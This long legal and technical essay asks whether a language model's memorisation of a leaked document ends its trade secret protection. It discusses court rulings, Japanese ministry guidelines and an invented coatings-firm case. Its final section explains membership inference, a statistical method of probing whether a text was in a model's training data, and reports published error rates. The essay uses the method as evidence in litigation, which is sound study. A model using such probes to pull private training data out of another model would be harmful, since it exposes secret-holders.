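# Does memorisation by a language model destroy trade secret protection?

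## What trade secret law protects and what a language model retains

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Recipes, customer lists, source code and manufacturing settings can all qualify. No office grants or registers the right, and it lasts as long as the information stays secret. A competitor who independently works out the same thing may use it. A patent owner, by contrast, publishes the invention and gets a monopoly of about twenty years in return.

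A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train such models on enormous collections of writing, much of it copied from the public web. A model can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. If one of those passages sets out a company's secret, the company, its rivals and the model's developer all need to know whether the law still treats the information as secret. The statutes predate this question and do not directly answer it.

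### The legal tests

The main federal trade secret law in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definition of a trade secret is at 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), available on govinfo, the US government's publishing service. Almost every state also has a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Sprankling's 2024 law review article, *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes the federal and uniform acts as almost identical in substance. Article 39(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets an international minimum standard; the Japan Patent Office publishes the text. Article 2(1) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), follows the TRIPS wording, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Japan has three requirements of its own, which its economy ministry, METI,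 explains in *Management Guidelines for Trade Secrets* (2003, last revised in March 2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts.

| Test | United States | EU and TRIPS | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Not generally known to others who could profit from it, nor readily ascertainable by them through proper means | Not generally known or readily accessible in the circles that normally deal with such information | Not publicly known |
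| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, arising from the secrecy | Commercial value because it is secret | Useful for business activities |
| Precautions | Reasonable measures by the owner | Reasonable steps, in the circumstances, by whoever lawfully controls the information | Managed as a secret, in a way that staff can recognise |

Secrecy is relative in all of these. Until 2016 the US definition referred to "the public"; Congress replaced those words with a reference to another person who could profit from the information. So a technique that every paint chemist knows is not a secret, even if nobody outside the trade has heard of it. More importantly for this question, information that anyone could in theory reach may still be secret if nobody in the trade has it or could get it without real effort. According to METI, secrecy does not end immediately just because information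 is disclosed on the dark web after a hack, or because it appears in a foreign publication that is unknown in the country concerned and would take considerable time and money to obtain. Neither US statute defines "readily ascertainable", but according to Sprankling, most courts look at the time, effort and expense someone would need to acquire or reproduce the information.

The three tests are also separate, and the Ninth Circuit's model criminal jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, lists them as distinct elements. A firm with excellent security still loses its secret if a rival independently discovers the same thing and publishes it. A firm that took no precautions has no trade secret, even if nobody ever tried to obtain the information. A model's output may therefore affect one test but not another. According to METI, a company that uses confidential information in its own generative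 AI does not lose its claim to have managed the information as secret merely because the system later outputs it, but handing the information to an outside AI provider might defeat that claim. Both points concern precautions, not whether the information has become publicly known.

Whether anyone misappropriated the secret is a separate question. Misappropriation under 18 U.S.C. 1839(5) means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using another's trade secret, and it generally depends on what the person knew or had reason to know. That includes knowing, before materially changing position, that the information was a trade secret and had been acquired by accident or mistake. "Improper means" covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. It excludes reverse engineering (working a secret out from a product), independent derivation and other lawful methods.

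### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a coatings firm has a 1,200-word memo whose secret is the combination of four process settings. A contractor bound by a duty of confidentiality leaves the memo on a public file server for nine days. During that time, a web crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, copies the memo. A developer then trains a model on a collection that includes this copy and releases the model as open-weight, so anyone may download its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

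The invented firm has a combination secret, meaning that the secret lies in how the elements fit together. TRIPS and the Directive cover information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and under the Ninth Circuit's instruction a combination can qualify even if every part of it is generally known. So a model that outputs one of the four settings does not obviously disclose the secret. The same may be true of a model that outputs all four scattered among dozens of other plausible numbers.

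### How a model comes to hold a passage

Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) describe training in three stages in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation. The invented memo would enter during the first stage, pretraining. The developer's software splits each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context. Across the whole collection of documents, training lowers $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, the penalty for giving the actual next token $x_t$ a low probability after the tokens before it.

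Most of what this process leaves in the weights is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a technical memo. General patterns cannot predict an arbitrary temperature or an unusual phrase, so the penalty on those tokens falls only if the weights come to carry something specific to that document. Each repetition of a passage in the training data pushes the weights further in the same direction, and larger models have more room for such detail. Hartmann and colleagues note that models can retain information present in only a few documents. A model could therefore retain the invented memo, but a single copy in a vast collection may also leave nothing that anyone could recover.

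In the two later stages, the developer trains the model on example prompts and responses, and then on ratings of its answers. These stages change how the model responds, but they do not necessarily remove what it retained from pretraining. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026), a lawyer's account of a preprint on copyrighted books, reports that three prominent models produced almost no verbatim text from the books in the researchers' initial tests. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, they reproduced up to 85–90% of a book that was not among those examples. The researchers concluded that the weights had contained the text before fine-tuning. Well-known books are a favourable case for memorisation because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, so the figure does not indicate how much of an obscure industrial memo a model would reproduce.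 But the result does show that a model's failure to reproduce a text is poor evidence that the text is absent from its weights.

A model retaining a text, the model repeating it and a person obtaining it are thus different events. A model retains the memo if the weights hold enough to reproduce it. Researchers can't determine this by reading the weights, so they measure how much they can extract with known methods. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this inherently underestimates how much the model retains. Whether a model repeats the memo depends on the input, the rule for choosing among probable tokens, and any filter the provider has placed on the output. A filter can block a passage without removing it from the weights. A provider can filter the output of a hosted model, which users reach only through the provider's service, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it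 without the filter.

To obtain the secret, a rival must also get the relevant output and have some reason to believe it. Models can produce plausible statements with no basis in their training data, which researchers call hallucination. Hartmann and colleagues observe that a long verbatim passage is unlikely to arise this way. But a model that was never trained on the hypothetical memo could produce four plausible process settings, and a rival without the memo could not easily tell memorised settings from hallucinated ones unless it ran the process.

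### When secrecy might end

Lawyers have offered three answers to the question of when, if ever, a secret in this position stops being one.

The strictest view is that secrecy ends when the text enters the training data. Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable come close to this in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), where they write that for systems designed to retain and reuse data "the loss of secrecy occurs at incorporation". They are right that once a model has absorbed a document, nobody can reliably remove it, but the authorities they cite are weaker. In *Waymo v. Uber* the court treated the mixing of Waymo's designs into Uber's engineering as irreparable harm. That is a ground for an injunction to protect a secret, which presupposes that the secret still exists. Their other example, a Federal Trade Commission order against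 the photo company Everalbum, concerned biometric data rather than trade secrets. The wording of the statutes is a larger problem for this view. "Generally known" and "readily ascertainable" refer to what people know or could find out, and a model's weights can contain text that no person knows or is able to extract.

For others, the answer depends on how practical it is to extract memorised text from a model. The law professor Camilla Hrdy, in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), says that liability for using ChatGPT to find someone's secret would depend first on whether the information is still a trade secret, given that AI can discover it. She adds that if simple prompting can extract information, it is arguably not subject to reasonable precautions. That second remark concerns AI companies guarding their own secrets, and it does not fit the invented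 coatings firm well, because the firm never controlled the model. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also warns that owners can easily forfeit protection if a model's output discloses the secret.

Sprankling expects courts to judge whether a secret is "readily ascertainable" by what AI can find rather than by what a person could, and notes that only a court ruling can settle the status of a particular secret. His main concern is AI that reconstructs a secret from scattered public information. The law could treat a model that reproduces a leaked memo differently, because piecing together public facts is ordinarily a proper means of acquiring a secret, whereas a memo that leaked through a contractor's breach was wrongfully disclosed.

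The answer most favourable to owners is that memorisation alone never ends secrecy. The law firm Kilpatrick comes closest to this view in its April 2025 article *Gen AI*. Kilpatrick argues that a secret that reaches training data through an obscure public posting will almost certainly stay hidden, because users do not know where or how to look. This is more a factual prediction than a rule of law. Kilpatrick supports it partly by describing AI output as newly created patterns rather than "mere recall of existing data", a description that is now hard to reconcile with the book experiments. The comparison with an obscure web page is also imperfect, because the file server in the invented case exposed the memo for nine days, while downloaded copies of the weights may circulate for years.

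The treatment of ordinary software still gives the owner a good argument. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that source code can remain a trade secret after a company sells the compiled program, partly because recovering the source from the program is difficult. Weights that anyone can download but nobody can read look similar, as long as recovering the secret from them is difficult. The argument therefore depends on how difficult extraction is, and the statutory wording supports the same conclusion. "Memorisation alone" may well be harmless to secrecy, but that reasoning does not cover a model that gives the four settings to any competitor who asks.

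No court seems to have chosen between these answers. In April 2026, IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* identified no reported decision on whether information is readily ascertainable because generative AI can surface it, and predicted that courts would treat AI like other public sources. (*Trinidad v. OpenAI*, an early AI ruling on trade secrets, concerned what a user had typed into ChatGPT.) In March 2026, Avery Williams, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), said he would be "quite surprised" to see nothing within six months. Those six months have passed. The law firm WilmerHale's monthly bulletin on trade secret rulings, *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), does not list the question among its August topics. WilmerHale's September list includes public disclosure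 and compilations of data, but not disclosure by a model. These lists are selective, so they may have missed a ruling in a less visible case.

For the invented coatings firm, then, the answer depends mostly on the facts. The first question is how the memo reached the model, and whether nine days on a public server ended its secrecy before training. If not, someone has to prove that the memo was in the training data and then measure how readily the model repeats it. The firm has the memo, so its test may succeed where a rival who has never seen it would fail, and the rival's chances must be tested separately. Court rulings on partial leaks, and on secrets that outsiders can work out from a product or database, bear on how difficult extraction must be to preserve secrecy and on what the firm and the developer must each show. Remedies come last, and the open weights matter again here because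 a developer can change its own copy of the model but not the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

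## How the text reached the model and whether that was already a disclosure

The first question is how the text reached the model, because whoever put it where a developer would train on it may already have ended protection. An owner who discloses a secret to a recipient with no duty of confidence can lose protection immediately, whether or not the recipient's model memorises the text, or the recipient trains a model at all. An owner whose documents were copied by a thief has disclosed nothing and is in a much better position, so it then matters what the model retained.

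| Route | Who passes the text to whom | What the recipient owes the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The owner uses a consumer chatbot | The owner, to the chatbot's provider | Usually no duty of confidence; the terms may allow training |
| An employee pastes the text in without authority | The employee, to the provider | Usually nothing, though the employee owes the employer a duty |
| The company uses a business account | The owner, to the provider | A contractual duty not to train on the text or disclose it |
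| A supplier trains on customer data | The owner, to the supplier, whose model may then reach other customers | Whatever the supply contract provides |
| A thief or careless contractor puts the text online | The thief or contractor, to anyone who finds it, including a crawler | Nothing, though a contractor may owe the owner a duty |

### When the owner types the secret into a chatbot

According to IPWatchdog, the first decision on this route is *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in January 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, sued OpenAI in July 2025 under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and on other grounds. She alleged that she had used ChatGPT to invent several "frameworks" for AI systems, including a companion device called Soul Shard, and that OpenAI had turned them into products such as ChatGPT Agent. Judge Jon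 Tigar dismissed the whole case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again.

Trinidad's trade secret claim failed on what she had pleaded. A plaintiff has to identify the secret and describe reasonable measures to protect it. Trinidad called her "protocols and frameworks" trade secrets and described no measures to protect them. She also said she had developed them in ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. Judge Tigar quoted the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, under which an owner who discloses a secret to people with "no obligation to protect the confidentiality" of it loses the property right.

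Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, but Tigar replied that owning information does not make it secret. She also argued that her consent should not count because the terms were an unfair take-it-or-leave-it contract. Tigar held that she had consented to disclosure by accepting the terms, whether or not a court would enforce the contract against her. This holding could also hurt better-prepared plaintiffs, because almost nobody negotiates a chatbot's terms.

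The order is weak authority, though. Tigar was ruling on a complaint, so he had no evidence about what OpenAI did with the text, and he did not analyse what its terms promised about confidentiality or training. Trinidad's copyright argument relied on her having published the work online, which might have defeated secrecy even if she had never used a chatbot. Tigar called the idea behind her claims "highly improbable" and noted that courts had repeatedly dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. No lawyer argued her side of the *Monsanto* point, and the order does not bind other district judges. A manufacturer with a real process secret and evidence of its precautions would have a different case from Trinidad's.

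*Monsanto* concerned pesticide data that a company had submitted to a federal agency, and the issue was whether the government had taken the company's property by using and disclosing the data. The sentence Tigar quoted has two conditions, that the owner makes the disclosure and that the recipient has no duty of confidence. Both were easily met in Trinidad's case, but several of the other routes by which text reaches a model do not meet both.

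There is also some tension between *Monsanto* and the statutory definition. If one AI provider is the only outsider that holds a secret, the secret is not "generally known" to the owner's competitors in any ordinary sense. The owner has more plausibly failed to take reasonable measures to protect it, and Tigar's order rests largely on that failure. The result for the owner is the same, but *Trinidad* is therefore not a ruling that information becomes public when it enters a model, and Tigar had no reason to ask whether ChatGPT had retained any of the plaintiff's information.

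### Rulings on privilege

Six weeks later, Judge Rakoff (2026) considered a chatbot's terms in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude, on his own initiative, to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later seized about thirty-one of these documents. Rakoff held that prosecutors could read them. They were not protected by attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, or by the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

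Trade secret lawyers cite the case for what Rakoff wrote about confidentiality. Claude's users had agreed to Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy, which let the company collect their inputs and Claude's outputs, train on both, and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He added in a footnote that if any of the information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by sharing it with any other third party.

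Neither judge went as far as IPWatchdog, which takes the two rulings together to mean that sharing a secret with a public chatbot, without safeguards, is legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world. *Heppner* involved no trade secret claim. Courts read privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them, and that reason does not apply to a manufacturer's process settings. Rakoff had also already rejected the privilege claim because Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered sufficient. But his method carries over to trade secrets. He checked what the terms accepted by the user allowed the provider to do, and a trade secret court would probably start there too.

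Other courts in 2026 were more protective of what people type into AI tools. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, describe four such decisions: *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X* in federal courts in Michigan and Colorado, *Tate v. Legacy* in the Texas Business Court, and *Assini v. Hayward* in a New York trial court. All four concerned work-product protection, which a litigant waives only by disclosing the material to an adversary or making it substantially more likely that an adversary will get it. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the *Warner* court called AI programs "tools, not persons". In *Assini* the judge refused to let the plaintiffs subpoena their opponent's entire ChatGPT account, and compared the provider's access to the data with that of a cloud storage company.

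Lawyers disagree about how deep the conflict with *Heppner* goes. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Tate* as an express split from *Heppner*, but Lee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the facts, since Heppner had a lawyer and used Claude without telling him. A trade secret owner can borrow only part of the reasoning, because work product protection can survive disclosure to an outsider who is not an opponent, while under *Monsanto* trade secret protection is lost if the outsider has no duty of confidence. However, the judge in *Assini* thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from a chatbot, and the judge in *Morgan* wrote that using AI does not end every expectation of privacy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate All Expectations of Privacy, Says Court* (2026). Rakoff,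 the judge in *Heppner*, took the opposite view of Claude's consumer policy. An owner arguing that a chatbot is more like a storage service than a stranger therefore has some judicial support, although none of it comes from a trade secret case.

### Business accounts

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) had to decide how far a protective order covering the parties' confidential documents should restrict the use of AI. The resulting provision keeps confidential material out of consumer AI tools unless a contract prohibits the provider from training on the material or disclosing it. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026) calls it one of the first detailed provisions of its kind.

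Business accounts can supply such a contract. IPWatchdog describes Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement as an express obligation not to train on customers' data or disclose it to third parties, and likens them to a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant. Under a further addendum, Anthropic keeps no inputs after screening them for abuse. A company that sends a secret to a provider on these terms has disclosed it to a recipient with a duty of confidence, as companies routinely do with consultants and toll manufacturers, so the rule in *Monsanto* does not apply. IPWatchdog considers it an open question whether an enterprise licence alone counts as a reasonable measure, and an opponent could point to whatever the provider retains for abuse monitoring.

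In such a contract, the promise not to train keeps the text out of the weights if the provider honours it, while the promise not to disclose creates the duty of confidence. Someone who switches off training on a consumer account may get only the first promise, so the setting makes memorisation unlikely but does not necessarily answer an argument based on *Monsanto*. Providers revise their terms, and the version in force when the user submitted the text is the one that counts. If text from a business account turned up in a model despite the contract, the provider would be in breach, and the owner's position would be closer to a theft victim's than to Trinidad's.

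### What Japan's guidelines say about generative AI

In March 2025, Japan's economy ministry (METI) added a note to its trade secret guidelines, *営業秘密管理指針* (2003), that distinguishes between a company's own generative AI and an outside provider. The note concerns "management units", which are parts of a company, such as a branch or division, that control their own information. If one unit uses a secret in generative AI, for example as training data, and the AI outputs it in another unit, that alone does not defeat the first unit's secrecy management, provided the first unit still manages the information as secret. According to a footnote, secrecy management may fail if the information goes to an outside provider.

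Some summaries go further than METI's "may". Hattori, Karakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Japan Trends and Developments*, attribute two more rules to the guidelines, but neither is there. One is that a company may lose protection if it lets an external service train on a secret in a way that could expose it to other users' queries. The other is that a company does not immediately lose protection if a corporate contract or an opt-out setting excludes training. A commenter on the draft did ask for something close to the second rule, according to METI's published replies, *「営業秘密管理指針（改訂案）」に対する主な御意見及びそれに対する考え方* (2025). The commenter wanted METI to confirm that secrecy management is not lost when the provider looks at inputs only for monitoring, or never accesses or stores them, including after an opt-out. METI replied that it would follow the technology and the debate and consider the point for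 the next revision. It clarified other wording in the note but did not add this confirmation.

A Japanese court may reach the same results as the rules that Hattori and colleagues describe, but it would be free to decide otherwise even if METI had adopted them, because the ministry's guidelines are not binding. The ministry presents the guidelines as one way of thinking about the statute and says that Japan's Supreme Court had not ruled on these requirements at the time of the revision. *営業秘密管理指針の改訂について* (角田, 2026), a lawyer's account from May 2026, reproduces the note and its footnote without the extra rules and treats the March 2025 revision as the latest.

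Other passages in the guidelines are more favourable to an owner. Storing a secret on an outside cloud service does not end secrecy management if the company still manages the information as secret. Disclosing a secret to a business partner without first signing a confidentiality agreement does not automatically end protection. According to METI, information that only particular people know may still count as not publicly known if those people keep it to themselves, even where they have no duty to do so. Under *Monsanto*, as Tigar applied it, disclosure to someone with no duty of confidentiality ends protection even if that person keeps the secret. In Japan, an owner who used a consumer chatbot could at least argue that the information had not become public, and the dispute would then be about the owner's precautions.

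### Employees who paste in their employer's secrets

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) recounts the best-known incident of this kind. In 2023, Samsung engineers uploaded proprietary source code to ChatGPT to optimise it and check it for errors, and Samsung responded by banning employees from using the tool. The incident did not settle whether the code was still legally a secret. The article also mentions *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, a Connecticut case in which a company sued a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and could still access the information after he lost his job.

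An employee who does this usually owes the employer a duty of confidence, while the provider usually owes the employer nothing. The *Monsanto* rule on disclosure to a recipient with no duty of confidence concerns disclosure by the owner, so it does not settle whether an employee's unauthorised disclosure ends protection. According to a summary that the court quoted in a notice in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, the federal act treats "the disclosure of a trade secret without the owner's consent" as one of three forms of misappropriation. If every unauthorised disclosure to a stranger extinguished the right, the prohibited act would also end the owner's protection against everyone else, even when hardly anyone had learned the secret.

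This route is awkward for employers because the employee is normally trying to do the job. Samsung's engineers, for example, were fixing Samsung's code. An opponent can say that they were acting for the company, so the disclosure was the company's own. IPWatchdog warns that employees who accept consumer terms without permission can unknowingly commit their employer to letting the provider train on the employer's data. Much then depends on what the employer had authorised, and a firm that told its staff to use whatever tools they liked will struggle to call the disclosure unauthorised. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) puts the burden of prevention on employers, and the Japanese ministry's security handbook contains a similar warning. In one of its scenarios, reproduced in METI's *「秘密情報の保護ハンドブック」・「限定提供データの指針」における生成AIに関する記載部分* (2024), an organisation is slow to set rules,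 and a staff member lets a tool with inadequate confidentiality terms train on a trade secret. The reasonable-measures test determines how good the rules have to be.

A recent California case suggests that courts do not regard an employer's secrets as lost merely because an employee has run them through AI tools. Capconvert sued its former employee Benjamin Brown, mainly over trade secrets that he had allegedly taken to a competing search-marketing business. In May 2026 the court granted a preliminary injunction. The record included an apparent prompt to an AI agent, according to law professor Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets* (2026). In July a magistrate judge found that Brown and his new company had violated an earlier restraining order. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that they kept running AI agents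 that they had developed with Capconvert's information or that still had access to it. These orders would make little sense if the information had lost protection when it reached the agents. But they are interim orders against the former employee's side, and an innocent outsider could raise arguments that he could not.

### Suppliers that train on customer data

The owner of a secret chooses its supplier and usually has a contract with it. If the contract allows the supplier to use the data only for the owner's work, the owner has disclosed the secret under a duty to limit its use, and training a general model on it is a breach. If the contract also lets the supplier use customer data to improve its products, the owner may have consented to the training. A confidentiality clause in the same contract would still distinguish the owner from Trinidad. The court would have to decide whether the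 permission covered training a model whose output other customers can see.

Training on a secret and giving other people access to the resulting model are separate acts, and the supplier may be liable for one without the other. METI distinguishes them in its guidelines on a related category, data that a business provides to a limited set of customers. Developing AI software with such data is in principle a use of it. Passing on the finished model is not unfair competition if the model has become something different from the data, but passing on a product that still contains substantially the same data counts as disclosing it. Disclosure means putting data where third parties could learn it, even if none of them has done so yet. METI did not write these guidelines for trade secrets. If a court adopted the same approach, a supplier that released a model able to reproduce a customer's memo would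 be disclosing the memo, but a supplier whose model had kept only general patterns would not.

Developers can also receive somebody else's secret in a dataset they bought. A misappropriation claim under the federal act requires knowledge, which Troutman Pepper Locke overlook when they describe such a purchase as likely to lead to a claim "regardless of intent". For secrecy, the important fact is that the owner never dealt with the developer and so never agreed to anything.

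### Text that someone else puts online

When a thief or a careless contractor puts a document on an open server, anyone who finds it can read it, and readers who know nothing of its origin owe the owner no duty. *Monsanto* again does not apply well, because the owner did not make the disclosure. But if enough competitors read the document, the information becomes generally known and the secret is lost, even though the owner did nothing wrong. The owner may still have a claim against whoever leaked it. Whether the owner can still enforce the secret against others depends less on consent, which decided Trinidad's case, than on who found the page or easily could have.

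A crawler's visit is weak evidence that the trade has learned a secret. The crawler copies the page without any person reading it and adds it to a collection that may run to billions of pages. No one in the trade learns anything from a copy that sits unread in a developer's private collection. However, some crawl collections, such as Common Crawl's, are free for anyone to download, and a document in one of them remains available after the original page has gone. An owner who only takes down the original file may therefore leave a second copy public, whether or not any model memorised the text.

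### The invented memo, and a variant

In the invented case, the coatings firm disclosed its secret only to a contractor who had a duty of confidence, and that disclosure did not end the secrecy. The firm did not agree to the contractor's leak or to anything that followed, which distinguishes the case from Trinidad. An opponent would probably focus on the nine days and on whether the firm should have supervised its contractor better. If the server's logs show that only the crawler fetched the file, and its copy went into a private collection, then no competitor had learned the four settings from the server by the time training began, and the firm has a strong argument that the secret was still intact. If the logs show that a rival downloaded the file, or if the crawl collection was public, that argument is weaker and the case law on brief and partial exposure becomes important.

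Suppose instead, still as an invented example, that the memo was never on a file server and that an employee of the firm pasted all 1,200 words into a consumer chatbot to turn them into instructions for new staff. The provider's terms at the time allowed it to train on what users typed. Far fewer people could have seen the memo this way, because there was no public page and only one company received the text. The firm therefore has a stronger argument than in the original case that the settings were not generally known.

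The firm is worse off on precautions and consent. An employee working on the firm's business accepted terms that permitted training, and the provider had promised the firm nothing. An opponent would cite *Trinidad* first. The firm could reply that Trinidad gave away her own information, whereas this employee had no authority to give away the firm's, but it would need a policy that staff knew about to make the reply convincing. That reply would hardly be available if the managing director had pasted in the memo. The firm would not need it if the memo had gone through a business account whose terms barred training and disclosure.

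If the firm loses this argument, the memo is no longer a secret, regardless of what the model retained. Even if it wins, the firm must still show that the model was trained on the memo, because a provider whose terms allow training on users' inputs may not have used this one.

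## Testing whether the text was in the training data

Few developers let outsiders search their training data, so the owner of a leaked document usually has to infer from a model's behaviour whether the document was there. The standard method is a statistical test called membership inference. It can work for large collections of documents, but it is weak for a single document that a developer used once, which is roughly the hypothetical coatings firm's situation. Markers planted in the document in advance give more reliable evidence, and finding the document in the training data is better still.

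### How a membership test works

Because training lowers the penalty on each token it uses, a text from the training data should have a somewhat lower loss than it would otherwise have had. The loss of a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the average penalty per token:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The simplest test computes this number and flags the text as training data if it falls below some threshold. But a standard confidentiality notice has a low loss under any competent model, and a page of unusual chemical names may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. Testers therefore try to correct for how predictable the text is anyway. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe several corrections, such as looking only at the least probable tokens or comparing the text with slightly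 altered versions of itself. The most useful one subtracts the loss under a reference model, ideally a model that is the same in every way except that its developer left the text out:

$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

A strongly negative score suggests that the target model was trained on the text. The tester sets the threshold by scoring texts known to be absent from the training data and choosing a value that few of them fall below.

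These tests require the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute them in private. A hosted service may not reveal them, and the owner would have to send the secret to the provider to run the test. Unless a contract protects the secret, this is the kind of disclosure that defeated Trinidad's claim. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a neutral arbiter could get the necessary access in a dispute.

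### Error rates and what they mean for one document

The true positive rate is the share of training texts that a test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text tends to raise both rates. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, which is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen other text. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

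AUC is a poor guide for a court because it averages over every threshold, including those that would wrongly flag a third of the documents that were not in the training data. A judge deciding whether one developer trained on one document needs to know what share of training documents the test detects when it rarely flags others by mistake. Researchers usually report this as the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

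The probability that the accusation is right also depends on how likely it was before the test. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the invented memo was in the training data, and the test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 such documents, 500 would be in the training data, and the test would flag 50 of them. It would also flag 95 of the other 9,500. So 50 of the 145 flagged documents, about 34%, would be in the training data.

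| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 34% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 48% |

An American civil claimant generally has to show that a fact is more likely than not. The same positive test result would fall short of that standard if the memo had a 5% chance of being in the training data before the test, but would easily meet it if the chance was 50%. A server log showing that a known crawler fetched the memo could raise the starting probability most of the way from 5% to 50%, so the firm should probably spend money on the log before it hires a statistician.

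### How well the tests perform

In 2024 Duan and colleagues ran five tests on the Pythia models, a research family with 160 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a public collection called the Pile. The results were close to chance, with no test reaching an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers typically go through a huge collection only about once, so each document has little effect on the model. Another is that documents held out of training overlap with the training data. About a third of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 77% of those in held-out code.

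Earlier studies had reported much better results, but mostly by comparing old texts that were in the training data with newer texts that could not have been. Maini and colleagues showed that a leading test was detecting the age of the text, not whether the model had trained on it. They compared Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had never trained on with articles from after 2023, and the test still separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.7, labelling the older text as training data.

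This left open whether better tests would succeed. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). For each target model they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of texts. Comparing the reference models that had trained on a text with those that had not showed how much training on it changed the loss. With ordinary training of one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for a smaller model. A litigant could hardly run this test on a commercial model, because it would require the developer's data and an enormous budget.

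*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a single leaked memo. It used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. The researchers repeated a late stage of the model's training with new documents inserted. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The model from the institute's original run was an almost perfect reference model, because it was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions.

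For new documents inserted once, the test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of them. A refinement that allows for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a reference model never exceeded 1.6%. If 5% of the documents tested were in the training data, only 17% of those flagged at the 3.8% detection rate would actually have been in it.

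The test detected some documents more easily than others. With a threshold set only for the question-and-answer network StackExchange, it detected 52% of the site's short posts. Repetition also made detection easier. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, although these figures are based on only about 100 pairs at each level. After the later stages that turn a model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

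The form of the text also affects the result. When the researchers inserted papers as LaTeX source, the typesetting code scientists write in, and then tested text from the PDF versions, they found only about a third of the effect. The invented firm should therefore test the memo as a crawler would have extracted it, since that text may differ from the firm's own file.

These results come from one small model. Larger models retain more, which should help detection, but Banaei and colleagues had advantages that a claimant would lack, including a nearly ideal reference. Their results give little reason to expect a test to identify one 1,200-word memo that a developer used once in training.

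### Why the false positive rate is itself in dispute

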